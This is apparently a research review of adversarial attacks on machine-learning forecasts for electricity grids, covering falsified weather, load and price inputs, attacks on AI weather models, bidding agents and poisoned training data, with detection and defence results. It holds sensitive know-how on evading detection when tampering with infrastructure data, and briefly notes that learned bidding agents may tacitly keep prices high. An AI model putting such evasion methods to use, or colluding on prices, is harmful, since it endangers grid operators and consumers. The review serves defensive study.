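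Average error probably understates the defence's benefit for the German model. An extra percentage point of error every day requires somewhat more reserve, while a single error of 46% could leave a grid seriously short of power. The test still favoured the defence, because the researchers used the same perturbation limit in training and testing. Even so, some individual attacks succeeded against the protected model. Heinrich and colleagues suggest combining robust forecasts for individual farms into a regional forecast instead, but nobody knows yet whether this would be as accurate as using weather maps.

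Solar forecasts show a similar trade-off. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) summarizes a 2021 study by Tang, Mao and Nelms in which attacks caused large errors in solar intensity forecasts. Adversarial training made those forecasts more robust but less accurate. Solar data offer one simple check, since output at night must be zero. In their own experiments, Kortmann and Cramer removed any false output at night because it would have made the attack easy to notice.

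### High winds and the power curve

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) attacked forecasts of wind speed itself in *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*. Models that make these forecasts can use past wind speed, temperature, pressure, humidity and wind direction. The attacker does not need to know the grid's operating state, which makes the attack easier to prepare, but without that knowledge it is hard to choose the hour when an error would do the most harm. According to Kortmann and Cramer, the study found that the forecasts are especially vulnerable when winds are strong.

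The way researchers set the limit may contribute to this. Yang and colleagues describe limiting changes to a percentage of the original value, such as 5% or 10%, to avoid simple statistical checks. A 10% limit allows a change of 0.5 m/s when the wind blows at 5 m/s, but 2 m/s at 20 m/s.

A turbine's power curve, which relates wind speed to output, determines how much such an error affects the grid. A typical turbine starts producing at about 3 m/s. Its output then rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, reaches its maximum at about 12 m/s, and stays there until the turbine shuts down at about 25 m/s to prevent damage. The table applies this simplified curve to a wind forecast that is 10% too high.

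| True wind speed (m/s) | Forecast wind speed (m/s) | True output | Forecast output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.6 | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | 11 | 58% | 77% |
| 15 | 16.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 26.4 | 100% | 0% |

Errors in forecasting strong winds are therefore risky in two ranges, on the steep part of the curve just below maximum output and near the shutdown speed. Between these ranges, even a large error in wind speed does not change the predicted output. Near the shutdown speed, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it hides an approaching loss of output, while a high forecast only makes the operator start unneeded plants. The last row exaggerates the effect on a whole region, since turbines in different places do not all reach 25 m/s at once.

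### Effects on dispatch and inertia

Heinrich and colleagues measured only forecast error. In *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2023) also simulated the effect on a power system. They falsified weather data from online services, passed the resulting wind and solar forecasts to an optimal power flow calculation, and tested the outcome on a standard 30-bus grid. They report severe economic losses and, in some cases, the collapse of the power system.

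As in the load simulations, the severity depends heavily on whether the operator can start other plants at short notice or import power. Here it also depends heavily on how much wind and solar power the simulated grid contains. The reported collapse is therefore evidence that false weather data can cause a physical failure, but weak evidence about how likely that is on a large grid.

*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* describes an attack on renewable forecasts that maximizes the grid's operating cost and carbon emissions. This can do more harm than maximizing forecast error, since a large error does little harm in an hour with plenty of spare capacity. However, such an attack requires much more knowledge of the grid's plants and limits.

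Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting*, studied another attack aimed at cost. Inertia is the resistance of a grid's frequency to sudden change, which comes from energy stored in large spinning generators. When a plant fails, the remaining machines slow slightly and release some of this energy, which gives reserves time to respond. The frequency at first changes at a rate of

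f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and E is the stored energy. If a 50 Hz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1,000 MW, its frequency starts to fall by 0.125 Hz per second. With half as much stored energy, it falls twice as fast.

Most wind and solar plants connect through power electronics and add little inertia unless their controls imitate it. Operators of grids with many such plants may therefore forecast inertia to decide how many spinning generators to keep running. If an attack makes the forecast too low, they pay for generators they do not need. If it makes the forecast too high, the frequency could fall too quickly after a failure. Kortmann and Cramer report that the attack by Chen, Sun and colleagues could significantly increase operating costs.

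Inertia forecasts also use third-party weather data, so a single false wind forecast could affect predictions of both wind power and inertia. The two errors might partly offset each other. An operator that overestimates wind will prepare too little other generation, but it will also expect low inertia and may keep extra spinning plants running. An attacker who wanted both errors to cause harm in the same hour might have to falsify the two forecasts separately.

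### One step upstream: AI weather models

A weather model supplies temperature, wind and cloud forecasts to many users, so an attack on it could affect load, wind and solar forecasts together. Traditional models use supercomputers to calculate the motion of the atmosphere from physical equations. AI weather models learn from past weather, and the newest can produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer.

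Both types start from an estimate of current weather on a global grid. Meteorologists produce it through data assimilation, which combines new observations with an earlier short-range forecast, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Satellites supply about 90% of the observations. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) argues that a hostile government or an intruder has several places to interfere because the satellites belong to many countries.

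Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, a Google model that they considered the best AI weather model at the time. GenCast predicts the global weather 12 hours ahead from its two most recent states, then repeats the process to forecast further ahead. Each prediction starts from random noise, which the model gradually turns into a weather map. Forecasters run the model several times to get a range of possible outcomes. The random noise makes the attack harder, because the false data have to work whatever noise the model starts from.

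The researchers chose 100 sites from the world's 1,000 largest population centres and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the weather data two days before that time and tried to produce extreme wind, heat or rain at the site. At the largest limit they allowed, the attack raised the forecasts by these averages:

- wind speed by 30.7 m/s over 12 hours
- temperature by 24.6°C
- rainfall by 221 mm over 12 hours

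The added wind speed alone exceeds the shutdown speed of a typical turbine, so a wind power model using that forecast would predict no output. Much smaller changes were enough to produce a forecast of weather in the most extreme 1% for the location.

Imgrund and colleagues' formulation lets the attacker make tiny changes all over the world. It requires the changes to average zero for each weather variable and limits their standard deviation, or typical size, across the whole grid, but it does not limit how many values the attacker changes. Imgrund and colleagues nevertheless describe the attack as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. They consider worldwide changes realistic because a satellite in polar orbit passes over every grid point about twice a day, but controlling 0.1% of the instruments would not by itself let an attacker change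 values everywhere.

The attack could also hide real events. In forecasts of past weather, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target area, moved Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans and erased the European heat wave of 2006. Hiding a heat wave could be more dangerous for an electricity system than inventing one, because the operator would plan for too little air-conditioning demand. But the attack lowered the forecast temperatures too far, to only 5–10°C around the North Sea, which forecasters would probably have questioned. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a more believable target temperature.

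### How detectable the changes are

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a chi-square test of variance could detect the increase in overall noise caused by the false data. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal amount of noise was constant and known exactly. Even so, the test detected only 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rainfall attacks. It detected more than 95% of attacks by two older methods, except for one method's temperature attacks, of which it detected about 46%.

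The chi-square test measures only the total amount of noise. False data could pass it and still form patterns that real weather rarely produces. Weather services also check whether observations agree with nearby and earlier readings. Imgrund and colleagues argue that such rules are too crude to catch these attacks, but the chi-square result does not establish that.

In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) are less confident that an attacker can easily escape notice. They require the altered data to stay close to the original and to preserve the natural relationships between nearby places and successive times. The false forecast must also match the attacker's target in one area and change little elsewhere. They tested earlier methods on another AI weather model, using rainfall data for 1,320 grid points in North America, and found it hard to meet all these conditions. The method from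 the German wind study changed the forecast in the target area but left visible alterations elsewhere.

FABLE separates the data into broad patterns and fine detail, then makes larger changes to the fine detail. Deng, Galib and colleagues report that this steers the forecast about as well as earlier methods while keeping the inputs more realistic. They therefore disagree with Imgrund and colleagues more about how much skill a hidden attack requires than about whether weather models are vulnerable. The heat-wave test gives some support to their concern about side effects, since the attack also removed extreme temperatures outside its target area.

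They also warn that confining changes to certain regions may create unnatural boundaries, but this criticism does not seem to fit the GenCast study, in which Imgrund and colleagues allowed changes over the whole grid. Both teams assume a white-box attacker, which they consider plausible because developers have published the internals of many leading weather models. If a weather service kept its model private, an attacker would find it much harder to learn how the model responds, because at one forecast every 12 hours, even 1,000 queries would take about 500 days.

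### What weakens an attack in practice

Averaging over many sites limits the effect of an attack when the sites' data arrive by separate routes. If an attacker shifts the forecast for one of a region's 50 equally sized wind farms by 20% of its capacity, the regional forecast changes by only 0.4% of total capacity. But if the forecast for all 50 uses one set of weather maps, as in the German model, the attacker can affect them together and averaging gives no such protection.

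Using several weather models can limit the damage in a similar way. If three providers' data lead to wind forecasts of 4,000, 4,100 and 4,200 MW, the average and the median are both 4,100 MW. If an attacker raises the middle forecast to 6,000 MW, the average rises to 4,733 MW, but the median rises only to 4,200 MW. The operator can also treat the disagreement as a reason to hold more reserve. This protection is weaker if the providers share observations or an underlying model, because the false data could then shift several forecasts in the same direction.

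Imgrund and colleagues doubt that running physical and AI models side by side is an adequate long-term defence. AI models sometimes predict extreme weather earlier and more accurately than physical models, so forecasters cannot tell from a disagreement which forecast is wrong. If they consult the physical model only when the AI model predicts extreme weather, they will also miss attacks that remove extreme weather from the AI forecast. A grid operator has an easier task than a weather service because it can prepare for both outcomes, at some extra cost, without deciding which forecast is right.

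Frequent updates also make an attack harder. GenCast produces a new forecast every 12 hours, so an attacker must keep influencing the data until the operator acts on a forecast. But repeated tampering could also help the attacker, because data assimilation carries earlier estimates into later ones and small changes might build up. Imgrund and colleagues did not test this, and they altered the finished global grid. A real attacker would have to alter observations before assimilation mixed them with other data.

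### From a false observation to a grid decision

The studies differ in how far they trace the effects of a falsified input. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) examined how false data can alter the predicted path of a tropical cyclone in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*. They combined GraphCast, another Google weather model, with a separate program that finds storms in its forecasts.

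| Study | What the attacker falsifies | Final result studied |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues | Wind speed forecasts | Wind power forecast |
| Yang and colleagues | Weather data for a wind model | Wind speed forecast |
| Ruan and colleagues | Weather forecasts | Operation and cost of a simulated grid |
| Chen, Sun and colleagues | Data for an inertia model | Operating cost |
| Imgrund and colleagues | Global weather grid | Weather forecast |
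| Deng, Galib and colleagues | Gridded weather data | Weather forecast |
| Deng, Santos and colleagues | Weather model's inputs or forecasts | Cyclone path |

None of these studies follows a falsified weather observation through to a grid decision. Ruan and colleagues start with a weather forecast that is already false, while Imgrund and colleagues stop once they have produced one. The effects found in the two studies can't simply be added together, because the changes that most mislead a load or wind model may be combinations that a weather model would never produce, even under attack.

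GenCast's 12-hour steps make this especially likely for load forecasts. The attacks on the Swiss load models could alter each hour's temperature separately. An attack through GenCast would more likely produce a smooth, believable change in the weather, and a load model would respond to it much as it does to an ordinary forecast error. Such a change could still do harm, because even a perfectly robust load model would predict too little demand if the weather forecast missed a heat wave.

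## Simulated attacks on price forecasts and automated bidding

Forecasts of load, wind and solar output are also the main inputs of many electricity price forecasts. Day-ahead prices tend to rise with demand and fall when wind and solar plants can cover much of it, so false data about any of these can produce a false price forecast. Most users of price forecasts are companies: factories that can choose when to consume power, battery owners, and virtual power plants, which trade and control many small generators, batteries or flexible loads as one. A false price forecast first costs these companies money, and it affects the grid only if enough of them change their plans at the same time.

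### From a price forecast to a schedule or a bid

A factory with spare production capacity and room to store its product can save money through demand response, which here means shifting its electricity use to cheaper hours. A scheduling program uses the next day's forecast prices to choose the hourly consumption with the lowest predicted cost. Companies generally have to commit to these amounts before the market sets the prices, as Cramer notes in *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*. The factory then pays the true price for each hour. The schedule must still stay within the limits of the machinery and storage, so a false price forecast can make production more expensive but can't make the schedule physically impossible.

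A battery can trade in two ways, which Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*. Small batteries, typically under 1 MW, often schedule themselves: the owner decides in advance when to charge and discharge. Larger ones usually submit bids that name the prices at which they are willing to do so. The lowest acceptable selling price is

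wear cost + V / η

where V is the value of keeping a megawatt-hour in the battery for later, and η is the share of stored energy that reaches the grid. The price forecast determines V. If V is €60, η is 0.9 and wear costs €10, the battery offers to sell at about €77 per megawatt-hour.

Such a bid limits the damage from some false forecasts. If an attacker makes the next hour look expensive when its true price is €30, a self-scheduled battery sells anyway, but the battery with the €77 bid stays idle. The bid doesn't protect against false prices for later hours, because those change V. If they double V to €120, the offer rises to about €143, and the battery misses a profitable sale at €100.

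The company that acted on the false forecast bears the loss, though part of it may be another company's gain. For instance, a battery owner who charges in an expensive hour pays more to the seller. In a virtual power plant, how the operating company and its customers share the loss depends on their contract. The operating company also has to predict its customers' demand. If it predicts wrongly, it commits to the wrong quantity and has to buy or sell the difference later.

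### Why the shape of the error matters

In this hypothetical example, a factory needs 4 MWh over four hours and can use between 0.5 and 1.5 MWh in each hour. The true prices are €40, €60, €100 and €80 per MWh. Using 1 MWh every hour would cost €280.

| Forecast | Predicted prices (€/MWh) | Planned use (MWh) | Average error (€/MWh) | Cost at true prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40, 60, 100, 80 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | €240 |
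| €50 too high in every hour | 90, 110, 150, 130 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50 | €240 |
| Peak swapped with cheapest hour | 100, 60, 40, 80 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 30 | €300 |

The factory has to buy 4 MWh under any schedule, so the uniform error of €50 per megawatt-hour adds €200 to every schedule's predicted cost and leaves the cheapest schedule the same. The swapped peak has a smaller average error, but it makes the factory use the most power when prices are highest and pay more than if it had ignored prices.

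Batteries behave almost the same way. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, prove that adding an amount k to every price changes the profit of a schedule by

−k(1 − η)T

where T is the energy charged during the day and η is now the share of that energy left after both charging and discharging. The formula holds for a battery that ends the day at the charge level where it started and is too small to move prices. With an efficiency of 90%, a uniform error of €50 changes the predicted profit by only €5 for each megawatt-hour charged, which matters only for trades that were barely worth making.

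A uniform error can become harmful if the company corrects it badly. Many markets cap prices, and a trader may lower any forecast above the cap to the cap itself. Mukherjee and Panda give an example with true prices of 5 and 10, forecasts of 7 and 14, a cap of 10 and trading costs of 4. With the raw forecasts, the battery trades and makes a profit of 1. After the cut, the forecasts are 7 and 10, and the difference of 3 no longer covers the trading costs. The battery stays idle, even though the forecasts are now closer to the true prices. Their study involves no attacker, but someone who pushed all forecast prices up towards a cap could erase price differences in this way.

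### A factory facing false German prices

Kortmann and Cramer tested how much such errors cost a factory that buys power in the German day-ahead market. Their price forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts all 24 hourly prices at once. Its inputs are the previous day's prices and the day-ahead forecasts of load, solar output, and onshore and offshore wind. They trained it on data from 2023 and 2024, holding out November 2024 for testing.

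The white-box attacker falsified these inputs either to move the price forecast as far as possible from its original value or, in the mirror attack, to flip the day's prices around their average so that expensive hours looked cheap. Kortmann and Cramer judged by eye that changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation in each input could go unnoticed, while larger ones were fairly easy to see.

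The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack did, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. The first attack tended to shift the whole day's forecast prices up or down, like the uniform error in the four-hour example. Kortmann and Cramer attribute its small effect partly to the fact that multiplying all prices by the same factor leaves the best schedule unchanged. A more direct reason that a shift has little effect is that the factory must produce a fixed amount.

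Their model factory normally uses 1 MW, can drop to half that, and can store three hours of production. They varied its spare capacity from 5% to 50%. Without an attack, demand response cut the month's electricity cost by 3.2% with 5% spare capacity and by 8.3% with 50%. Under attacks small enough to be hard to notice, the factory kept about 90% of this saving at every level of spare capacity. With 50% spare capacity, the saving would therefore fall from 8.3% to roughly 7.5% of the bill.

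More flexible factories lost more euros because they had larger savings to lose, but they lost a greater share of those savings only when the changes were very large. At five times the limit that Kortmann and Cramer considered hard to notice, the mirror attack eliminated the savings, while the other attack left more than 70% of them.

Small attacks may do little because a schedule changes in jumps. In the four-hour example, an attacker who raised the €60 forecast for hour 2 to €75 would not change the schedule, since hour 2 would still be the second cheapest. The schedule changes only when the false price exceeds hour 4's €80. Kortmann and Cramer found that larger attacks caused more of these jumps, especially in flexible factories.

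They also modelled four real kinds of electrolysis plant, which use electricity to make metals or chemicals. The table shows results for November 2024 under the mirror attack. The small attack is the largest they considered hard to notice, and the large one is five times that size.

| Plant | Normal power (MW) | Saving without attack | Cost of small attack | Cost of large attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
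| Copper | 15 | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | 2.3 | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | 90 | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | 100 | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

The small attack removed between 4% and 7% of each plant's saving. Only the aluminium plant ended up worse off than with steady production, and only under large attacks. The hydrogen plant's loss of €40,900 is enough to matter to its owner, although it is less than 1% of the plant's electricity bill.

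The attack's effect also depended on the season. When Kortmann and Cramer repeated the test for every month of 2024, the most flexible factory still benefited financially in summer under the largest attack, but in winter the same attack reduced the benefit to about zero. Solar output gives summer prices a strong daily pattern, with cheap hours around midday, and the attacker couldn't reverse it.

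The 90% figure isn't a worst case. The mirror attack is a simple guess about what would mislead a scheduler, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that a more careful design could do more damage. Monthly totals may also hide a few bad days. However, the attacker knew everything about the forecasting model, which few outsiders would. The German load, wind and solar forecasts are also public, so a company could compare the copy it received with one from another source, which could reveal changes too small to see on a graph.

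### Batteries and outside attackers

*Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024) studies a black-box attacker who knows neither the price forecaster nor the scheduling program. The attacker trains a substitute model for the whole chain, using the net-load forecasts the company receives and the buying and selling commitments it makes. Without predicting prices, the substitute estimates how a change in the net-load forecast would alter the battery's trades. The attacker then uses it to alter the forecast so that the trades move towards a constant level, assuming that constant operation earns less than trading on price differences.

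Cramer simulated every day of 2019 with three price forecasters. With either of two neural networks, profits fell quickly as the changes grew, and then became losses. In one example, the battery charged between 6 and 7 in the morning, when the price was at its peak. Profits fell much more slowly with the third forecaster, a linear regression designed to keep the influence of each input small. But when there was no attack, profits were considerably lower with the regression than with the neural networks, much as adversarial training made the load and wind models less accurate on ordinary days.

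Batteries seem easier to harm financially than factories. *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management* (Cramer) simulated attacks on a battery and a chlorine plant and reported considerable financial losses, particularly for the battery. A factory has to buy power anyway, so a bad schedule only raises its bill somewhat. A battery that only trades energy earns all its income from price differences, so a bad schedule can make it lose money, for example by buying energy at €100 and selling it at €40.

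The black-box attack requires less knowledge of the models but more knowledge of the company. The company's past commitments are normally confidential, and Cramer assumes that the attacker can monitor both incoming and outgoing data. The substitute model would be hard to train if the company kept its bids secret, even if its weather and load data came from public sources. Cramer also tested a wide range of changes without establishing which would go undetected, so the losses can't be compared directly with the 90% that the German factory kept.

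### Pretrained models in a virtual power plant

A small company that lacks years of its own data may prefer a large pretrained time-series model, which learns from many datasets and can then predict a new series with little or no further training. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied three such models: TimesFM, the commercial TimeGPT, and TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to forecasting. The models predicted electricity demand rather than prices, but a virtual power plant needs demand forecasts to decide how much to buy or sell.

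Shi and colleagues' design has three layers. Meters send readings to local control centres, which check the data and make the forecasts. The virtual power plant uses the forecasts to trade and also examines device logs for signs of intrusion. They tested two black-box attacks on the meter readings. In one, the attacker queries the forecaster to find changes that mislead it. In the other, the attacker uses a generator to produce realistic-looking anomalies.

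The control centre's detector combines six small models that use different evidence, such as the time of day and the shape of the forecast. One check hides the latest part of the readings, predicts it from the earlier part, and compares the prediction with the hidden readings. A seventh model accepts or rejects the data. Shi and colleagues trained all seven together by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They penalised missed attacks and false alarms.

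The F1 score measures detection and is high only if the detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. The ranges cover three datasets: regional demand in the United States, national demand in Romania, and individual customers' consumption. The first two rows use the better of two training methods.

| Forecaster and detector | F1, query attack | F1, generated anomalies |
|---|---|---|
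| TimeLLM with new detector | 0.92–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| TimesFM with new detector | 0.78–0.94 | 0.95–0.99 |
| TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detector | 0.15–0.32 | 0.16–0.31 |

The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that rejected every reading would have scored 0.67. The researchers paired genuine readings with falsified versions, so about half the test data was false.

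In a separate comparison of detection methods, the new detector caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly rejected 2.2% of genuine data. An ordinary neural network given the same kinds of evidence caught 94.8% and wrongly rejected 3.4%. Attacks would be much rarer in practice than in the test. If one batch of readings in 1,000 were false, the new detector would raise about 23 false alarms for each attack it caught.

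Repair therefore has to be safe for genuine data too. The repair program separates the rejected readings into a slow pattern and fine detail, then weakens the detail, using a similar stretch of the same customer's past data as a guide. If no past stretch is similar enough, the program makes no repair and the system uses a simple forecast based on recent values. On average, repair reduced the squared error between the input data and the genuine readings by 35% to 83%. It reduced the error that the attack added to forecasts by 39% to 89% for TimeLLM and by 9% to 45% for TimesFM. Repairs made the forecast noticeably worse in only 2.1% of cases under normal conditions but in 9.7% during rare events, when the program could repair only 55% of the rejected data.

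Despite these reductions, much of the false data's effect remained. Shi and colleagues measure error on a scale where 1 is the error of a flat line at the average of the genuine readings. For the US regions, the query attack scored 2.42 before repair and 1.58 after, so the repaired readings were still worse on average than the flat line. TimeLLM's forecasts recovered better than the readings did, but TimesFM's recovered much less. A few extreme cases may dominate these averages. But if the typical attack was close to that large, simpler checks might have caught many of the same attacks, and the high detection scores are weak evidence of how well the method would detect subtle ones.

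The audit layer uses a language-model agent, Claude Code, to read device logs. The agent may report an attack only if it cites log entries that exist, and a person must approve any action. In a simulated power grid, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alarms over 30 days. Fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised 8 false alarms. The agent caught all seven attacks that used malicious commands, but only two of the four that gradually falsified measurements, the type closest to the attacks in this section.

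Shi and colleagues tested the audit separately from detection and repair, using different attacks. They didn't simulate any trades, so the study can't show how much money the defence would save. They also didn't design an attack to evade the detector, though a patient attacker with access to the forecaster could try one.

### Agents that learn to bid

A company can also replace the forecast and the bidding program with a single learned agent. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes an agent that chooses a bid based on past observations and, after the market clears, uses the result to adjust its strategy towards higher profits. The study examines whether several agents can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between them, but not how they respond to false data.

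Published attacks on learned bidding agents are hard to find, and the nearest studies concern agents that control electricity use or the grid. Wan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response*, developed a method that finds which of a demand response agent's inputs are most vulnerable to small changes. They believed theirs was the first attack on such an agent. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) treats false observations as a way to alter the load on a power system. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, successfully attacked several agents that had won a grid-control competition. These results make it likely that bidding agents are vulnerable, but they don't show how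 much money an attack would cost.

Researchers have tested bidding agents under changes in conditions that weren't caused by an attacker. *PowerZooJax* (2026) trained agents to bid for generators on a small test grid, where they earned about £395,000 a day. When load was 10% higher or wind output 5% lower, the agents still earned more than a strategy of bidding with a fixed, medium price increase. Such tests don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks. For example, the German wind model in the previous section barely reacted to random changes but failed badly under deliberate ones of the same size.

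Learned agents may also make false data harder to notice. A trader can compare a price forecast with another provider's before using it, but an agent that turns data directly into bids produces no forecast to compare. An unusual bid may also look like a clever strategy. The agent's owner can still check the inputs and limit its bids.

### When wrong bids add up

One misled trader usually has little effect on the grid. The aluminium plant in the German study can vary its consumption by 45 MW, less than 0.1% of the market's 60,000 MW demand. The market replaces a missing bid with the next cheapest, and the price barely moves.

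The effect grows when many companies use the same false data and respond in the same hour. According to Yi and colleagues, California has more than 13 GW of storage. If a tenth of it charged at 1.3 GW in an evening hour instead of discharging at the same rate, other plants would have to supply an extra 2.6 GW. That could raise prices for everyone and, if supply was already tight, use up operating reserve. The companies don't have to use the same forecasting model, because the false data could reach them through a common weather service or a public load forecast.

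Prices provide some protection because they rise as more batteries charge, and batteries that bid a maximum buying price then stop. Yi and colleagues include this feedback in their model for storage large enough to move the market, but the results for small factories and batteries assume that prices stay fixed. The feedback works better with bids than with self-schedules, which go ahead at any price. If mistaken bids reach the day-ahead market, the operator can see the extra demand and start more plants, but fewer plants can respond if companies change their plans only shortly before delivery.

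False data may be most dangerous when it misleads both traders and the grid operator. Suppose an attacker makes tomorrow evening look windier than it will be. The operator expects more wind power and prepares too few other plants. Price forecasts also fall, so factories plan to produce more and battery operators plan to charge. Demand then rises just when supply falls short. Day-ahead bids would reveal the extra demand in time, but they would not reveal the wind shortfall.

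Some attackers may be market participants. *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets* (Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo, 2025) considers participants who make undetectable changes to input data. A company that profits when prices rise would have a motive to mislead many buyers at once, while someone who only wanted to hurt a competitor could mislead just that competitor.

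## Experiments with poisoned training data

Unlike the attacks on load, wind and price forecasts described above, a single poisoning attack can affect every later forecast until someone retrains the model on clean data. But stored records are usually harder to reach than a live weather feed, and engineers normally test a new model before they use it. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) note in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality of Neural Power System Optimizers* that researchers have studied poisoning less than evasion, partly because they assume that training data are more secure than operating data.

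### Load forecasts from corrupted histories

In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) tested how well four kinds of model forecast load after being trained on corrupted historical data. Hong describes it as the first paper in the load forecasting literature to formally address cybersecurity. It appeared a year before the Swiss study by Chen and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first.

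The researchers took hourly loads from a public 2012 forecasting competition, multiplied randomly chosen records by random factors, trained four models on the corrupted data, and used them to forecast load a year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and doesn't square large ones, was the most robust, followed closely by ordinary linear regression. A neural network ranked third, and fuzzy interaction regression, whose coefficients are ranges instead of single numbers, was the least robust. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts once the corruption was extensive.

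The same team then looked for models that would tolerate more poisoned data. In *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018), three robust regression models did better than the original four, and L1 regression did best. Ordinary regression minimizes squared errors, so a record that is 50% wrong counts 100 times as much as one that is 5% wrong. L1 regression minimizes absolute errors, so the record that is 50% wrong counts only ten times as much.

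Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) published a follow-up using the same competition data, *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*. They trained five models on data from 2005 and 2006 and tested them on genuine loads from 2007. The table gives the MAPE when the attacker raised the chosen records by an average of 50%. The individual changes varied widely, and about one in six lowered the load.

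| Model | No false records | 40% false | 50% false | 60% false | 70% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 5.2% | 17.4% | 22.7% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Reweighted least squares | 5.3% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 21.9% | 29.2% |
| Support vector regression | 6.3% | 6.9% | 8.9% | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| L1 regression | 5.3% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| Weighted support vector regression | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 9.6% |

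If an error of 10% counts as failure, ordinary regression had already failed when 40% of the records were false. Reweighted least squares failed at 50%, and L1 and support vector regression failed at 60%. The new weighted model did not fail until 80%, when its error reached 19.3%.

A simple case explains most of this pattern. Suppose a model has to describe all the readings with one number. Least squares chooses their mean, and L1 regression chooses their median. If the attacker raises a share k of the readings by an average of p, the mean rises by about

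k × p

which is 20% for the 40% column and 35% for the 70% column, close to the errors of ordinary regression. The median stays among the genuine readings as long as they are the majority, and it depends on how many false readings lie on each side, not on how extreme they are. When the attacker lowered 40% of the records, L1 regression's error rose only from 7.4% to 8.2% as the cuts deepened from 20% to 60%. Ordinary regression's error rose from 9.9% to 24.6%.

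The weighted model starts from an L1 fit and then reduces the influence of suspicious records. Each record gets the weight

exp(−|γ − m| / s)

where γ is the size of the record's error under the first fit, m is the median of these errors, and s is their typical distance from m. A record whose error is five such distances from the median keeps less than 1% of its influence. This works well as long as the first fit roughly follows the genuine data. When most records are false, the first fit follows the false ones and the weights may favour them.

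Robust regression works best against a few large changes. With 5% of the records roughly tripled, L1 regression's error did not rise, while ordinary regression's error reached 10.0%. Robust regression hardly helped against small changes to every record, because it relies on most of the records being genuine. When Luo and colleagues raised all the records by an average of 15%, the five models had errors between 11.3% and 12.8%.

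This last result matters most for judging the danger, because an attacker who can rewrite 40% of a two-year archive, about 7,000 hourly records, can probably rewrite all of it. Changing random records by 50% also leaves obvious jumps from one hour to the next. Luo and colleagues fed the corrupted data straight to the models, although they note that several winning teams in forecasting competitions cleaned their data before training. The benchmark therefore measures each model's robustness to uncleaned data, and it probably overstates the effect of crude corruption on a company that cleans its records.

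More carefully planned changes to the training data may remain after cleaning. Yue, Hong and Wang, in *Descriptive Analytics-Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting*, warn that a coordinated attack can make existing outlier checks ineffective. Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, designed an attack on linear regression. According to the review *Data Poisoning* (2024), they altered past loads, past temperatures or both, and all three versions made the forecasts worse even when detectors were in use.

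An operator would notice a day-ahead forecast that was 20% too high every day, because the actual load becomes known within hours. Forecasts for the years ahead can't be checked as quickly. Luo and colleagues warn that historical data with falsely low loads could lead companies to build too little generating and network capacity. Planners might not discover the mistake until demand had outgrown the grid, although they usually compare several sources before they invest.

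### Poisoned dispatch models

Poisoning can also affect a model that chooses generator output. Agah and colleagues tested three optimization proxies on a simplified optimal power flow problem for a standard 200-bus grid. During training, the penalty method discourages outputs that break limits but doesn't prevent them. DC3 corrects each output in a fixed number of steps, and LOOP-LC maps every output into the permitted region.

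The attacker altered the loads in the training samples to push the proxies towards too much generation. The attacker could change each load by up to 75%. The cost gap in the table is the average difference from the optimal cost, as a share of that cost. The limit gap is the average distance between an output and the nearest permitted one.

| Design | Cost gap, clean | Cost gap, poisoned | Limit gap, clean | Limit gap, poisoned |
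|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 11.4% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11.0% | 0 | 0 |

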